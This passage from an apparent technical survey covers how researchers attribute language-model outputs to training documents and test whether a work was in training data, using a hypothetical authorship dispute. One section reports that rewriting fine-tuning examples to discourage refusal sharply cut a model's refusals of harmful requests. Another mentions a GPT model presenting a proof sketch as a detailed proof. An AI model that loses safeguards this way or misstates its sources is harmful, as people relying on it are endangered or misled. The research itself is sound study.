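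*MAGIC* (2025) replaces the approximate derivative with an exact one, the metagradient. This is the rate at which the query loss responds to a small change in each training example's weight, calculated through every step of the actual training run. *GUILD* (2026) describes the obvious way to compute it, which is to save the model after every step and work backwards. The REPLAY procedure saves far fewer copies and recomputes the rest as needed. According to *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026), this takes an amount of compute comparable to training the model.

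One metagradient scores all the training documents for one query, but each new query requires another pass through the whole training run. MAGIC's scores apply to one specific model, with its own data order and random choices, so they suit a dispute about a particular proof better than TRAK's averages do. But the developer may have to plan for metagradients before training. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025), which reports computing them for models with up to 2 billion weights, describes changing the training procedure so that metagradients predict how the model behaves.

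An exact derivative may also be impossible to compute in practice. Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026), in *MathaMAGICal*, applied MAGIC to a model with 86 million weights that was learning arithmetic. The running metagradient grew by 0.4 to 0.5 percent per step. Over 30,518 steps, that multiplies it by more than 10⁵⁰, which exceeds the limit of the common 32-bit format, about 10³⁸. Nearly half the scores were infinite or undefined. Windows of 100 steps gave stable results, but they cover only a tiny part of a training run.

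### Tracing a concept instead of a sentence

An influence query is normally a particular string of words, so the highest-scoring documents may match its wording or incidental details. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) instead traces a direction in the model's activations that represents a concept. If a(x) is the activation for an input x and v is the direction, the dot product vᵀa(x) measures how strongly the concept is present. Its gradient replaces g_q, and the rest of the formula stays the same.

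In one test, researchers fine-tuned a model partly on objectionable opinions. When asked about revenge, the model recommended buying a weapon on the black market and added remarks about identity checks and free-speech law. To summarise the influential training examples, the researchers grouped them with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into recognisable features. Ordinary influence functions pointed to groups about legal terms, tax relief and cooking, while tracing the direction for "evil" pointed to groups about oppression, conspiracy theories and crime.

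Scoring 1,000 examples took about 20 minutes with or without the new query, not counting the time spent inverting the Hessian. A crude approximation that only compares each example's activations with v took 57 seconds, but it sometimes failed when the training examples were unlike the test questions.

In mathematics, an auditor might look for a direction that represents cutting a network into tightly connected pieces, then find the training documents that strengthened it. This could identify a paper that uses Brandt's idea in unfamiliar notation. But the auditor would have to find the direction first, and Kowal and colleagues worked with broad traits in fine-tuned models, which are much easier to isolate than a lemma. The result would also be more useful for identifying a body of literature than for choosing between two authors in it.

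### Matching text

A much simpler approach is to search the training data for the model's words. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) does this across trillions of training tokens, finding the longest stretches of an output that appear word for word in the data. Its index, a suffix array, sorts every position in the data by the text that follows it, much as a dictionary sorts words. A search can then repeatedly halve the range it has to check, so a trillion positions need only about 40 halvings. The program ranks the matching documents with BM25, a standard formula that gives higher scores for shared words, especially rare ones.

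Lee and colleagues call such matching "corroborative" and methods that estimate a causal effect "contributive". OLMoTrace can find a sentence from Brandt's note in the model's proof, but it doesn't show whether the proof would have been different without the note. If a hundred documents contain the sentence, OLMoTrace doesn't show which ones affected the proof.

Exact matching is also easy to defeat by renaming variables. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code changed in this way. Each new name broke the match into short fragments that many documents share, so the true source of a longer passage often no longer ranked first. Mathematicians often rename variables too, so a proof that takes every step from Brandt could have the same problem if it calls the network Γ where she called it G.

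### Who can run these methods

The gradient methods need the model's weights and the text of the candidate documents. Some need a good deal more.

| Method | What it stores | Work for a new query | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | Curvature estimates for each layer | Gradients of all candidate documents, shared by a batch of queries | Final weights, candidate documents |
| TRAK | Compressed gradients from several models | One query gradient per model, then a search | Several trained models or checkpoints, training documents |
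| LoGra | Compressed gradients | One query gradient, then a search | Final weights, candidate documents |
| TrackStar | Compressed gradients | One query gradient, then a search | As for LoGra, plus statistics from the training software |
| SOURCE | A few checkpoints and their curvature estimates | Gradients at several points in the run | Checkpoints, training documents, training schedule |
| MAGIC | Enough saved states to replay the run | About as much as training the model | The full training data in its original order, the code and the random settings |
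| OLMoTrace | A searchable index of the text | A text search | Training documents, but no weights |

Someone who can only chat with a model can't run any of these methods. If the weights are downloadable, an outsider can score a chosen document with EK-FAC or LoGra, but can't compare it with the rest of a secret training set. For a model like GPT-6 Astra, only the developer, or an auditor it lets in, could do that. OpenAI could in principle score Andreas Thom's conversations against the proof he asked about, if it has kept them.

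Even with full access, the search might not reach the original author. Grosse and colleagues studied only pretraining, so their scores don't cover what a model learns from later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. If Brandt's lemma reached a model only through synthetic data, a search could correctly rank that synthetic text first without leading to her note.

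## How accurate influence estimates are for large models

An influence score predicts how a model would differ if its training data were changed. Researchers can check the prediction by making the change, retraining the model and measuring the difference. They have done so thousands of times with small models and occasionally with models of 7 billion parameters. Agreement between the predicted and measured differences ranges from almost perfect to no better than chance.

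### Ways of checking a score

The most direct check is leave-one-out retraining, which means deleting Brandt's note and training the model again. If the loss on her lemma rises by about as much as the score predicted, the output depended on the note and the method estimated the effect correctly. Retraining is expensive, and it usually involves random choices, such as the order of the documents, so one pair of runs can't separate the effect of removing the note from the effect of those choices.

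Most researchers therefore remove a large share of the data at once. Park and colleagues introduced the linear datamodeling score (LDS) for this purpose in their work on TRAK. The researcher draws, say, 100 random halves of the training data and retrains the model on each. For each half, the method's prediction is the sum of the influence scores of the documents in it. The LDS is the rank correlation between these predictions and the retrained models' actual outputs, averaged over many queries. For one query and M subsets without ties, it is

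1 − 6 × (d₁² + d₂² + … + d_M²) / (M(M² − 1)),

where each d is the gap between a subset's predicted rank and its actual rank. A score of 1 means that the order is perfect, and guessing would give about 0. In this invented example, the ranks show how probable Brandt's lemma is after training on each of five subsets.

| Subset | Actual rank | Rank predicted by method X | Rank predicted by method Y |
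|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| D | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| E | 5 | 4 | 4 |

The squared gaps add up to 4 for method X and 14 for method Y, so X scores 1 − 24/120 = 0.8 and Y scores 1 − 84/120 = 0.3. Of the ten pairs of subsets, X puts eight in the right order and Y puts six, while guessing would get about five.

A high LDS shows that a method can predict how an output responds to large random changes in the data, but the method could still be wrong about the influence of Brandt's note, which would be one of thousands of documents in each sum.

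Researchers can also delete the highest-scoring documents, retrain the model, and compare the result with deleting the same number at random. If deleting the highest-scoring documents does much more damage, they matter as a group. Some of them may still be irrelevant, and the method may have missed other documents that matter.

Researchers can also take documents known to state a fact and record how highly the method ranks them. This check takes less compute because it needs no retraining, so they can use it on large models. If the documents rank highly, the method can lead an auditor to relevant text, which would help Brandt show that her note came first. A high ranking doesn't establish that the note affected the model, because the model could have learned the same fact elsewhere.

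### Early doubts

In 2020 Basu and colleagues warned that influence estimates were fragile in deep networks. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* calls the link between the scores and actual retraining "tenuous", because the formula assumes a unique minimum, which is unrealistic for such networks.

Bae and colleagues asked in 2022 what the scores do approximate. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) summarises their conclusion that practical calculations can track a "proximal response" rather than the result of leaving a document out. Grosse and colleagues later estimated this narrower quantity, which is the effect of adjusting the finished model to fit one document better or worse. A score can estimate that effect accurately and still disagree with the result of retraining.

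More recent theory is more favorable to the formula. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) show that influence functions approximate unrolled differentiation when training is long enough, even if no single setting of the weights is best. They treat each training run as a random draw from a distribution of possible models, which the training data determines. In one small example, removing a data point changed the average prediction only modestly but made the retrained models disagree much more. A method that estimates only the change in the average would miss this increase in disagreement.

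### Predicting the outputs of retrained models

In *Bergson*, Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) compared four methods on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. They fine-tuned it on the WikiText dataset, retrained it 400 times on different subsets and tested the methods' predictions for 50 passages. The last column below converts their ordinary correlations into the approximate share of subset pairs that each method would order correctly, assuming that predictions and outcomes follow a joint normal distribution.

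| Method | LDS | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | 0.983 | 93% |
| SOURCE | 0.387 | 64% |
| EK-FAC | 0.257 | 60% |
| TrackStar | 0.184 | 57% |

MAGIC shows that accurate attribution is possible in principle, but the methods efficient enough to search a pretraining corpus did far worse.

Random differences between training runs lower the LDS, so a poor score might reflect noisy retraining more than a bad method. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, measured this effect. Let λ be the variance between runs on the same subset, divided by the variance that the choice of subset causes. If the researcher averages R runs per subset, the ordinary correlation becomes

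measured correlation = true correlation ÷ √(1 + λ/R).

For an image classifier, λ was 3.43, so even a perfect method would score only about 0.48 with one run per subset. For GPT-2, λ was 0.39, so the ceiling was 0.85 with one run and 0.96 with five. Noise of this size can't explain scores of 0.2 or 0.3.

Averaging EK-FAC's scores over ten trained models made them considerably more accurate, and Vary and colleagues obtained an LDS of 0.464 for GPT-2 this way. But like TRAK's averages, these scores don't describe one particular model. The tests take a lot of compute even at this scale. The GPT-2 results drew on 8,000 fine-tuning runs, 20 for each of 400 subsets. Vary and colleagues' corrections for noise can reduce the number of runs by a factor of two to five.

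### One example at one step

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, tested something closer to Brandt's case. They removed one example from one training step, continued the run, and measured how the final model's loss changed. They then checked whether the scores ranked the examples by their actual effects.

Deng and colleagues first found that the existing formulas assumed the simple update rule for the weights. Most developers instead use AdamW, which also keeps running averages of past gradients and gives each weight its own step size. The researchers derived a version of the formulas for AdamW and compared the two versions.

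| Model and fine-tuning data | Step size | Simple rule | AdamW version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, WikiText | 0.0001 | 0.372 | 0.734 |
| GPT-2, WikiText | 0.00001 | 0.480 | 0.842 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, Alpaca | 0.000006 | 0.156 | 0.276 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, Alpaca | 0.0000005 | 0.330 | 0.665 |

The improvement is large, but the billion-weight Llama model was still hard to predict unless the steps were very small. The formula assumes that the effects of each weight change are proportional to its size. This introduces a small error at every step, and the errors accumulate, so accuracy fell with larger steps and with more training after the example. If Brandt's note appeared early in pretraining, the calculation would have to track the note's effect through a very long training run.

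### Short windows and whole runs

Lee and colleagues ran into the same limit with MAGIC. They trained models of 86 and 152 million weights from scratch on a mixture of half web text and half synthetic arithmetic. The training problems involved multiplying and then adding, while the test problems involved adding and then multiplying. For example, a model had to start with 7, add 45 and multiply by 3 to get 156. The larger model solved all 200 test problems.

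The scores were accurate over short stretches of training. For the 152-million-weight model, they had an LDS of at least 0.86 in four 100-step windows, and at least 0.99 in three of those. For the whole run of the smaller model, Lee and colleagues limited the size of the metagradient to stop it overflowing. The resulting scores were finite, but their LDS was only 0.22 in one run and 0.17 in another. With 12 subsets per run, neither result was statistically distinguishable from chance.

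Accuracy also depended on the training recipe. Windows on the smaller model had an LDS of 0.90 to 0.99 when each step used 512 blocks of text. A 400-step window scored −0.08, and a window with only 64 blocks per step scored 0.08. Lee and colleagues varied the number of steps and the batch size together, so their separate effects are unclear. When they changed the optimiser's settings to make the metagradients more stable, the model failed to learn the arithmetic at all. A developer that chooses a recipe to improve attribution might therefore lose the ability it wanted to study.

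Even an accurate ranking applied only to the training run it came from. When Lee and colleagues changed the random seed, batch size or optimiser, the new ranking of the same blocks was almost uncorrelated with the old one, with correlations between −0.01 and 0.09.

Patterns across whole types of text were much more stable. Worked examples and simple arithmetic facts were consistently overrepresented among both the most helpful and the most harmful blocks. When retrained without the worked examples, the model solved no problems, compared with 148 after random deletions of the same size. Without the code examples, it solved 139. The worked examples had the same format as the test, which probably accounts for part of the difference. Still, the result supports claims about a body of literature more strongly than claims about one paper in it.

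### Finding documents that state a fact

When a model correctly answers that Warsaw is the capital of Poland, the documents ranked most influential often don't state that fact. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) cites two earlier results. Chang and colleagues found that BM25, the keyword formula, was better than their own TrackStar at locating passages that state a fact. Ruis and colleagues used EK-FAC on models with 7 and 35 billion weights and found documents supporting a fact among the top 500 in only 30 to 55 percent of cases.

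This is not necessarily a flaw in influence scores. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) points out that the goal of attribution is to find causal influence, not similar wording. If a model could learn about Warsaw from tables, travel guides and football reports, one sentence stating that it is the capital might have had little effect. A low ranking for that sentence would then be correct. It could also be an error, though, and only retraining can show which.

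#### Training with and without the evidence

Sindlinger and colleagues trained GPT-2-type models from scratch on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens, once with all the data and once without the sentences that contained a chosen fact or grammatical pattern. They kept the queries that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong, because the removed sentences probably explained the difference. Then they checked whether influence functions ranked those sentences highly.

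For phrases such as "There are few cars", up to 86 percent of the top ten sentences contained the relevant pattern. For reflexives, as in "The boy hurt himself", at most 30 percent did with the largest model. For facts, at most 35 percent of the top ten sentences mentioned both halves of the fact, such as Warsaw and Poland, and 26 percent did for a model trained on Wikipedia.

Keyword search (BM25) found the reflexives perfectly, did as well as the best influence method on one other grammatical pattern, and did worse elsewhere. The comparison on facts was unfair to BM25 because Sindlinger and colleagues ranked sentences by their influence on a correct statement minus their influence on a wrong one. That leaves BM25 little to match except the name of the answer. BM25 improved substantially when they used the correct statement alone.

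Many of the other highly ranked sentences were still relevant. With K-FAC, a simpler relative of EK-FAC, 66 percent of the top ten for Wikipedia facts mentioned only one of the two names, while 19 percent mentioned both. Some of the single mentions may have helped, because frequent mentions of "Paris" in training make a model more likely to give it as an answer, but they would be useless to an author looking for the source of a claim.

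Models trained on the filtered data also got many of the facts right. The Wikipedia model had learned about 660 of the facts its data supported. After Sindlinger and colleagues removed the sentences that joined the two names, a new model still got roughly 400 of them right. The filter may have missed some sentences, and a model can sometimes guess correctly. Even so, deleting every text that states Brandt's lemma might not stop a model from producing it.

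#### Invented facts

Yu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, a model with about 4 billion weights, on documents about made-up functions, each of which always returns the same value. They invented the functions so that no other text could have taught the model the answers. They then measured how many of the N documents about a function ranked in the top N.

With one document per fact, TRAK found about 90 percent and EK-FAC 70 percent. When 50 differently worded documents stated each fact, TRAK's figure fell below 10 percent and EK-FAC's to 45 percent. The larger pool of documents is probably not the main reason for these drops, because adding more facts had a much weaker effect. Yu and colleagues also added irrelevant documents that copied the format of the question, which reduced TRAK's figure to almost zero. On a second task, which used invented rules for sorting objects, no gradient-based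 method found more than 32 percent.

BM25 did well throughout because the function names and the words in the rules were distinctive. A lemma in unfamiliar notation might share few distinctive words with a proof that uses it.

Yu and colleagues fixed part of the problem with two simple changes. They switched to the log-odds loss and counted only each document's highest-scoring tokens, which raised the share of correct documents by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method. In one setting with 50 documents per fact, the share for a simple dot product of gradients rose from 1 percent to 100 percent. Low scores in older tests may therefore reflect poor choices in the calculation as well as a basic limit on attribution. Yu and colleagues tested single-token answers, though, and a proof has thousands of tokens that may depend on different documents.

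### Deleting the most influential examples

Yu and colleagues also tested whether the documents they ranked highly affected the model, by removing the top documents for a separate set of factual questions and retraining with eight random seeds. At the largest removal, taking out the documents EK-FAC ranked highest reduced accuracy by 30 percent with the usual loss and by 46 percent with both changes. For TRAK, the log-odds loss increased the drop from 8 to 40 percent.

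Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, got much weaker results from deletion. They studied which fine-tuning examples taught four models, with 1 to 7 billion parameters, to decline unanswerable questions. They used EK-FAC to identify the most helpful and most harmful 2.5 percent of the examples, deleted them or doubled their weight, and retrained with the data in the same order. The effects were small and inconsistent, sometimes went in the wrong direction, and were not reliably larger than those of changing random examples.

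Rewriting the responses in the same examples worked far better. The researchers repeated the experiment with refusals of harmful requests, using OLMo2-7B. On HarmBench, a standard test of such refusals, the original model scored 0.841.

| Change to the fine-tuning data | Examples with helpful scores | Random examples |
|---|---|---|
| Delete them | 0.825 | 0.806 |
| Rewrite them to discourage refusal | 0.416 | 0.631 |

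The scores located examples closely connected to refusal. But a model depends on examples only if it would behave differently without them, and deleting these changed very little. One plausible explanation is that the remaining examples taught the same behaviour. If so, an auditor could find a document that the model did not need for a proof, even though the document is highly relevant and changing its contents would have changed the proof.

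Quirke and colleagues had more success with deletion in another 7-billion-weight model, whose developers had filtered hazardous biology from its training data. The team fine-tuned the model on 130 million tokens, mostly from a dataset for studying such knowledge, and used MAGIC to score every token for its effect on a biosecurity test. Retraining without the top-scoring 10 percent of tokens raised the test loss by 0.062, compared with 0.003 for removing random tokens.

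The two results are compatible because MAGIC is more accurate than EK-FAC, Quirke and colleagues removed a larger share of the data, and a model's loss can change without changing whether it refuses. Quirke and colleagues' result is also a single comparison for a whole test, so it shows that the top tokens mattered as a group, but not which document the model learned a particular answer from.

### The distance to a frontier model

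Researchers in these studies retrained models with up to 7 billion weights, but they repeated only the fine-tuning stage for the largest ones. Sindlinger and colleagues retrained models from scratch on up to 5.6 billion tokens, but their largest model had only a few hundred million weights. GPT-6 Astra's training text has more than 10 trillion tokens, about 1,800 times as many as Sindlinger and colleagues' largest dataset and about 77,000 times as many as Quirke and colleagues' dataset.

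Researchers who work with larger models usually have to replace retraining with another check. Heo and colleagues tested their one-bit compression by retraining GPT-2, and it predicted the results better than other compression methods did. Retraining OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion weights would have taken too much compute, so they measured how closely the compressed scores matched EK-FAC's. On GPT-2, agreement with EK-FAC had correlated with LDS, at 0.95 for agreement near the top of the ranking and 0.84 for the whole ranking.

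That supports EK-FAC as a reference for comparing compression methods. But a perfect copy of EK-FAC's ranking would include its mistakes, and EK-FAC ordered only about 60 percent of pairs correctly in Quirke and colleagues' test on GPT-2. The results for the 32-billion-weight model therefore show that the compression works well, but they are much weaker evidence about whether the documents it finds affected the model.

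Larger models may be easier to study in one respect, because the passages ranked most influential for Grosse and colleagues' largest model were closer in meaning to the query than those for a small model. But people judged this by reading the passages, and nobody tested the rankings by removing the passages and retraining the model.

### One document among billions

#### Small effects and noisy runs

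The GPT-2 experiment allows a rough estimate of how hard it would be to verify a single document's effect. Its training set had 4,656 chunks of text. If the chunks' effects add up, the variance across random halves is 4,656/4, or 1,164, times the variance of one chunk's effect. Vary and colleagues measured the variance between runs at 0.39 times the variance across halves, or about 454 times the variance of one chunk's effect. The square root of 454 is about 21, so the noise between runs is about 21 times as large as a typical chunk's effect.

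A researcher would need about 3,600 independent runs with the chunk and another 3,600 without it to detect such an effect at two standard errors. If the ratio of 0.39 also held for a billion documents, the noise would be about 10,000 times a typical document's effect, which is too much for any developer to average away by retraining a frontier model.

If no other text contained Brandt's lemma, her note could have a much larger effect on the lemma than an average document would. The closest comparison is Yu and colleagues' tests with one document per fact. The better methods did well in those tests, but they had to choose among only about 50 documents.

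#### Near-duplicates

The forty textbooks that repeat Brandt's lemma are an example of the opposite case. Suppose that each of the 41 texts, meaning the textbooks and Brandt's note, independently has an even chance of teaching the model the lemma. With all of them in the training data, the model fails to learn the lemma about once in 2 trillion runs. Deleting any one text raises this to about once in a trillion, a change no experiment could detect. Leave-one-out retraining would therefore find no effect for any of the texts, although the model would not have learned the lemma if all 41 had been removed.

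A better test would be to delete all 41 texts together and retrain. An auditor would first have to find them all, and Yu and colleagues' results suggest that restatements are harder to find when there are many of them. The test would also show only that the model depended on the texts as a group. The only reason to credit Brandt over the textbook authors would be that she published first.

#### Which run to test

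Random variation also affects what retraining can prove. The model that wrote a disputed proof came from one run, with one order of documents. If a model retrained without Brandt's note fails to produce the lemma, the cause may be the order of the documents rather than the missing note. If it does produce the lemma, it may have learned it from a text that had little effect in the original run. Both possibilities are realistic, given Lee and colleagues' finding that rankings don't carry over between runs.

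A developer could reduce this problem by repeating the original training run with the same random choices and leaving out only the note. MAGIC estimates the result of this comparison. Repeating the run would still require the saved settings and enough computing power to train the model again.

#### Several stages of training

The assumption that the final weights are the best ones for all the data is especially doubtful for frontier models, which train in several stages. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* explains that a model may have partly forgotten an earlier stage by the end of training. SOURCE can treat the stages separately, but Quirke and colleagues' GPT-2 test, in which its LDS was modest, used only a single stage of fine-tuning.

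Reinforcement learning also makes influence harder to estimate, because the model trains on its own attempts. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* points out that changing one example can change the data the model later learns from. Suppose Brandt's note helped a model solve a few problems early in reinforcement learning, and the rewards led it to practise her technique thousands of times. A calculation that treated those later attempts as fixed would leave out most of the note's effect.

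## How to test whether a work was in the training data

Brandt's note can have influenced a model's weights only if the note, or text derived from it, was in the training data. An influence score can't establish whether either was, but outsiders can sometimes test for this without the developer's help. Some tests require only the ability to send prompts.

### Scores and error rates

Membership inference is a statistical test of whether a given text was in a model's training data. Models tend to have a lower loss on text they trained on than on similar text they didn't, and the test relies on this difference. The difference can be very small for a single document. A page of stock phrases has a low loss whether or not the model trained on it, and one training pass over an unusual page may hardly change its loss.

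The tester picks a score, such as the loss, and sets a threshold. A text is classified as seen if its score falls below the threshold. The true positive rate is the share of seen texts that fall below it, and the false positive rate is the share of unseen texts that do. Lowering the threshold lowers both rates.

Researchers often report a single number instead, the AUROC or AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that a randomly chosen seen text gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen unseen one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. The AUROC summarizes the test's performance across all thresholds, including many that would be useless for an accusation. Suppose the scores of seen and unseen texts follow normal distributions with the same spread, and the AUROC is 0.82. At a threshold where the test wrongly flags 20 percent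 of unseen texts, it correctly flags about 67 percent of seen ones. At a threshold where it wrongly flags only 1 percent, it correctly flags only about 15 percent. Brandt needs the stricter threshold, because with the looser one, a fifth of the writers whose work the company never used would get the same result as she did.

Zhang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Distillation Data from Reasoning Models*, report both kinds of figure. They studied distillation, in which a developer fine-tunes a small model on questions together with a larger model's traces and answers. An outsider may have a question but not the trace that went with it. So the researchers gave the small model the question and recorded the probability p of each of the first 300 tokens it generated. On questions from its fine-tuning data, the model was nearly certain of more of its tokens. The score is the average of

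(τ − p)^α

over the tokens whose probability is below a reference level τ. The researchers set τ to 1 and α to 0.6, and they treat a low score as a sign of a seen question.

For a 32-billion-weight model fine-tuned on about 800 questions, the test had an AUC of 0.918 but a true positive rate of only 0.470 at 1 percent false positives, so it missed more than half of the seen questions. Setting α to 1 raised the AUC slightly, to 0.920, but lowered the true positive rate to 0.320. Choosing between the two versions by AUC would therefore mean using the one that catches about a third fewer seen questions at that false positive rate.

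At this threshold, a positive result is 47 times as likely for a seen question as for an unseen one. It should raise an auditor's estimate of the probability of exposure from 50 percent to about 98 percent, or from 1 percent to about 32 percent. A negative result is much weaker evidence and would lower a 50 percent estimate to about 35 percent.

Those were also the best results in the experiment. On two other datasets, a model of the same size had AUCs of 0.728 and 0.649. A few hundred fine-tuning questions are also much easier to detect than one note among trillions of tokens of pretraining text.

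### Books and news articles

Commercial services often withhold the probabilities that such scores need, so researchers have designed tests based on the model's answers. Rosenblat, O'Reilly and Strauss (2025), in *Beyond Public Access in LLM Pre-Training Data*, applied one such test, DE-COP, to 34 books from O'Reilly Media, the technical publisher that Tim O'Reilly founded. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote three paraphrases of each paragraph, and the model under test had to pick the original from the four versions. The researchers asked each question with the options in all 24 orders, to cancel out any preference for a position. They averaged the results for each book and compared books published before the model's training cutoff with those published after it.

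| Model | AUROC, paywalled text | AUROC, public text | Originals picked in books from after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.54 | 0.64 | 31% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 0.56 | 0.55 | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 0.82 | 0.64 | 78% |

The 0.82 for GPT-4o is evidence that OpenAI trained on at least some of the paywalled text. But a high success rate proves little by itself. In books it could not have trained on, GPT-4o still picked the original 78 percent of the time (last column), when guessing would give 25 percent. It could often distinguish a person's prose from a machine's paraphrase without having seen either.

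The result therefore depends on a comparison with only five later books. Rosenblat and colleagues used 26 of the 34 books with GPT-4o, two of them only for calibration, and five of the other 24 came out after the cutoff. The 95 percent confidence interval for the AUROC of 0.82 runs from 0.60 to 0.96. With five comparison books, the lowest observable false positive rate above zero is 20 percent, so the study can't establish how the test performs at 1 percent. The sample of single paragraphs was much larger, but the AUROC there was only 0.64. If scores were normally distributed, a test with that AUROC would catch about 3 percent of the paragraphs the model had seen, at a 1 percent false positive rate.

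Older books might also seem more familiar to a model because language and subject matter change over time. To check this, Rosenblat and colleagues tested GPT-4o Mini, which has the same cutoff as GPT-4o, and found almost no difference between older and newer books. This is somewhat reassuring, but a smaller model may be worse at both recognizing dated language and remembering books. The researchers also acknowledge that some excerpts could have reached OpenAI through users' queries.

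*Evidencing Unauthorized Training Data from AI Generated Content using Information Isotopes* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tests single expressions instead of whole paragraphs. Information isotopes are expressions that mean the same thing in a given passage, as "big" and "large" often do. The researchers give a model a passage and ask it which of several isotopes the author used. For nouns, six commercial models answered correctly an average of 76.1 percent of the time on news articles from 2022, which they had probably trained on, and 54.5 percent of the time on articles from 2024, which came out after the models did.

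With one passage of up to 256 words, the test classified about 68 percent of cases correctly for GPT-3.5. Averaging 40 passages raised accuracy above 99 percent. This improvement is expected, because averaging 40 independent scores reduces random error by a factor of about six. But averaging doesn't remove a systematic difference between the groups. If the 2022 news was easier for the models to predict simply because they had trained on more text about that year's events, the averaged result would look just as decisive. The method also needs about 10,000 words to fill 40 passages, while Brandt's short note might supply only three or four passages.

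### The missing comparison set

*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) objects that a test is convincing only if the tester can calculate its false positive rate. In Brandt's case, that rate is the chance that a model not trained on her note would give an equally suspicious score. Measuring it directly would require training such a model. Testers usually compare the note with other texts instead, but this works only if the note is effectively a random draw from the same set as those texts, made independently of the model. The later O'Reilly books and the 2024 news articles don't meet that condition because they differ systematically in date. Other notes from 1983 would differ in author, subject and fame.

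Publication causes another problem, because a published text can affect other texts in the training data. Suppose the forty textbooks quote Brandt's note. A model trained on the textbooks alone could give her exact sentences a lower loss than sentences from notes that nobody quoted. The tester would wrongly conclude that the model had trained on the note itself.

### Making a random choice before publication

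An author can create a valid comparison set by making a random choice before she publishes. One way is to plant a canary, a made-up string that she inserts into her document. She draws it at random from N possible strings and keeps the others private. Once the model is available, she ranks all N strings by their loss. If the model never trained on the published string, every rank is equally likely, so

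P(the published string is among the k lowest losses) = k/N.

With 1,000 strings, the published one has a 1 in 1,000 chance of coming first by luck. The author knows this false positive rate exactly, whatever else was in the training data.

Zhang, Das and colleagues also recommend watermarking training data, and randomised copies apply the same logic to ordinary prose. Suppose Brandt were writing her note today and found 20 places where two wordings would do equally well. She could toss a coin for each, which would select one of about a million possible notes. Later she could compare the model's loss on the published version with its loss on a thousand of the other possible versions. DE-COP looks similar but doesn't choose the original at random. The original is always the version a person wrote, which is how GPT-4o could do so well on books it had never seen.

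A canary works only if training on it leaves a detectable trace. Potts (2026), in *The archai of palimpsestic memorization*, describes an experiment in which models memorised part of a string after training on it once, but only with batches far smaller than those used for leading models. An author might therefore have to repeat the canary in many documents, which would make it easier for a developer to notice and remove.

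For work already in print, such as a note from 1983, the remaining method that Zhang, Das and colleagues accept is extraction, which means getting the model to reproduce a substantial part of the text. The passage should not be quoted in other documents. It should also be hard to predict, because a model can seem to have memorised a string that it could have put together from other things it learned, as Potts warns.

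#### The palimpsest test

A developer may already have made a suitable random choice by shuffling its training data. Kuditipudi, Huang, Zhu and colleagues, including Potts, used this random order in a test published in 2025. The test relies on the fact that examples from early in training tend to leave fainter traces in a language model than later ones. In Potts's data for OLMo-2 7B, the loss on an inserted text fell from about 2.74 to 2.48 within 25 steps, then rose gradually to between 2.50 and 2.55.

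To test whether model B derives from model A, the tester takes a sample of A's training examples and correlates each example's position in the training order with the log-probability B assigns to it. If the order was random and B is unrelated to A, the correlation should be close to zero. With 10,000 examples, chance would typically produce a correlation of about 0.01 in either direction, so even 0.05 would be strong evidence that B derives from A. The test still works after fine-tuning, and one version needs only text that B generated.

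The test compares whole models, so Brandt couldn't apply it to her note alone. But suppose A's developer had published its training data, including her note. If another company's model turned out to derive from A, she would have evidence that her note had helped to train that model too, even if that company had disclosed nothing.

### Ideas in different words

These tests depend on wording, or on the exact examples a developer used. DE-COP counts a paraphrase as a wrong answer, and a canary is a meaningless string. Suppose a model trained not on Brandt's note but on a lecture that explains her lemma in modern notation. A test on the note's sentences would correctly come out negative, although the model had learned the lemma from a text based on her work. If the model had instead trained on the note and retained the idea but not the wording, the negative result would be wrong.

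Potts suggests that learning the content of a text can also affect the probability of particular strings, though more diffusely than memorising it word for word. A tester could look for this effect by scoring many restatements of the lemma. But a model might also give these restatements high probabilities if it had learned the lemma from another author or could derive it from general knowledge. The tester also couldn't build a proper comparison set, because it would have to consist of equally natural lemmas that Brandt could have published but didn't.

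### Showing that a work was absent

A negative membership test can't prove that a developer didn't use a work, because these tests miss too many texts that were in the training data. A training cutoff before the work's publication is better evidence, but the developer sets and reports the cutoff, and a draft or earlier edition may have existed long before the official publication date. Rosenblat and colleagues therefore excluded all books published in a model's cutoff year and new editions that might repeat older text.

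#### Secret problems

Keeping a work secret can keep it out of the training data, just as publishing it after the cutoff can. First Proof, a series of tests organised by mathematicians, uses research problems that people have solved but not published. For the first round, in February 2026, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) posted ten questions with encrypted answers in *First Proof* and released the answers about a week later. If the answers stayed secret, a model that solved a problem during that week could not have copied the author's proof from its weights or its context.

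The contributors' comments show that the ideas behind a proof are much harder to keep secret than the proof itself. Martin Hairer had earlier posted a short sketch of his proof on his homepage, and a GPT model quoted it as if it contained a detailed proof. Tamara Kolda found that the best AI answer to her question had an insight she had missed. A keyword search then led her to an existing paper with the main idea, though she couldn't be sure it was the only source. Before releasing the questions, the team had also tried them on commercial models with data sharing switched off, but Google still retained chats for 3 days and OpenAI for 30.

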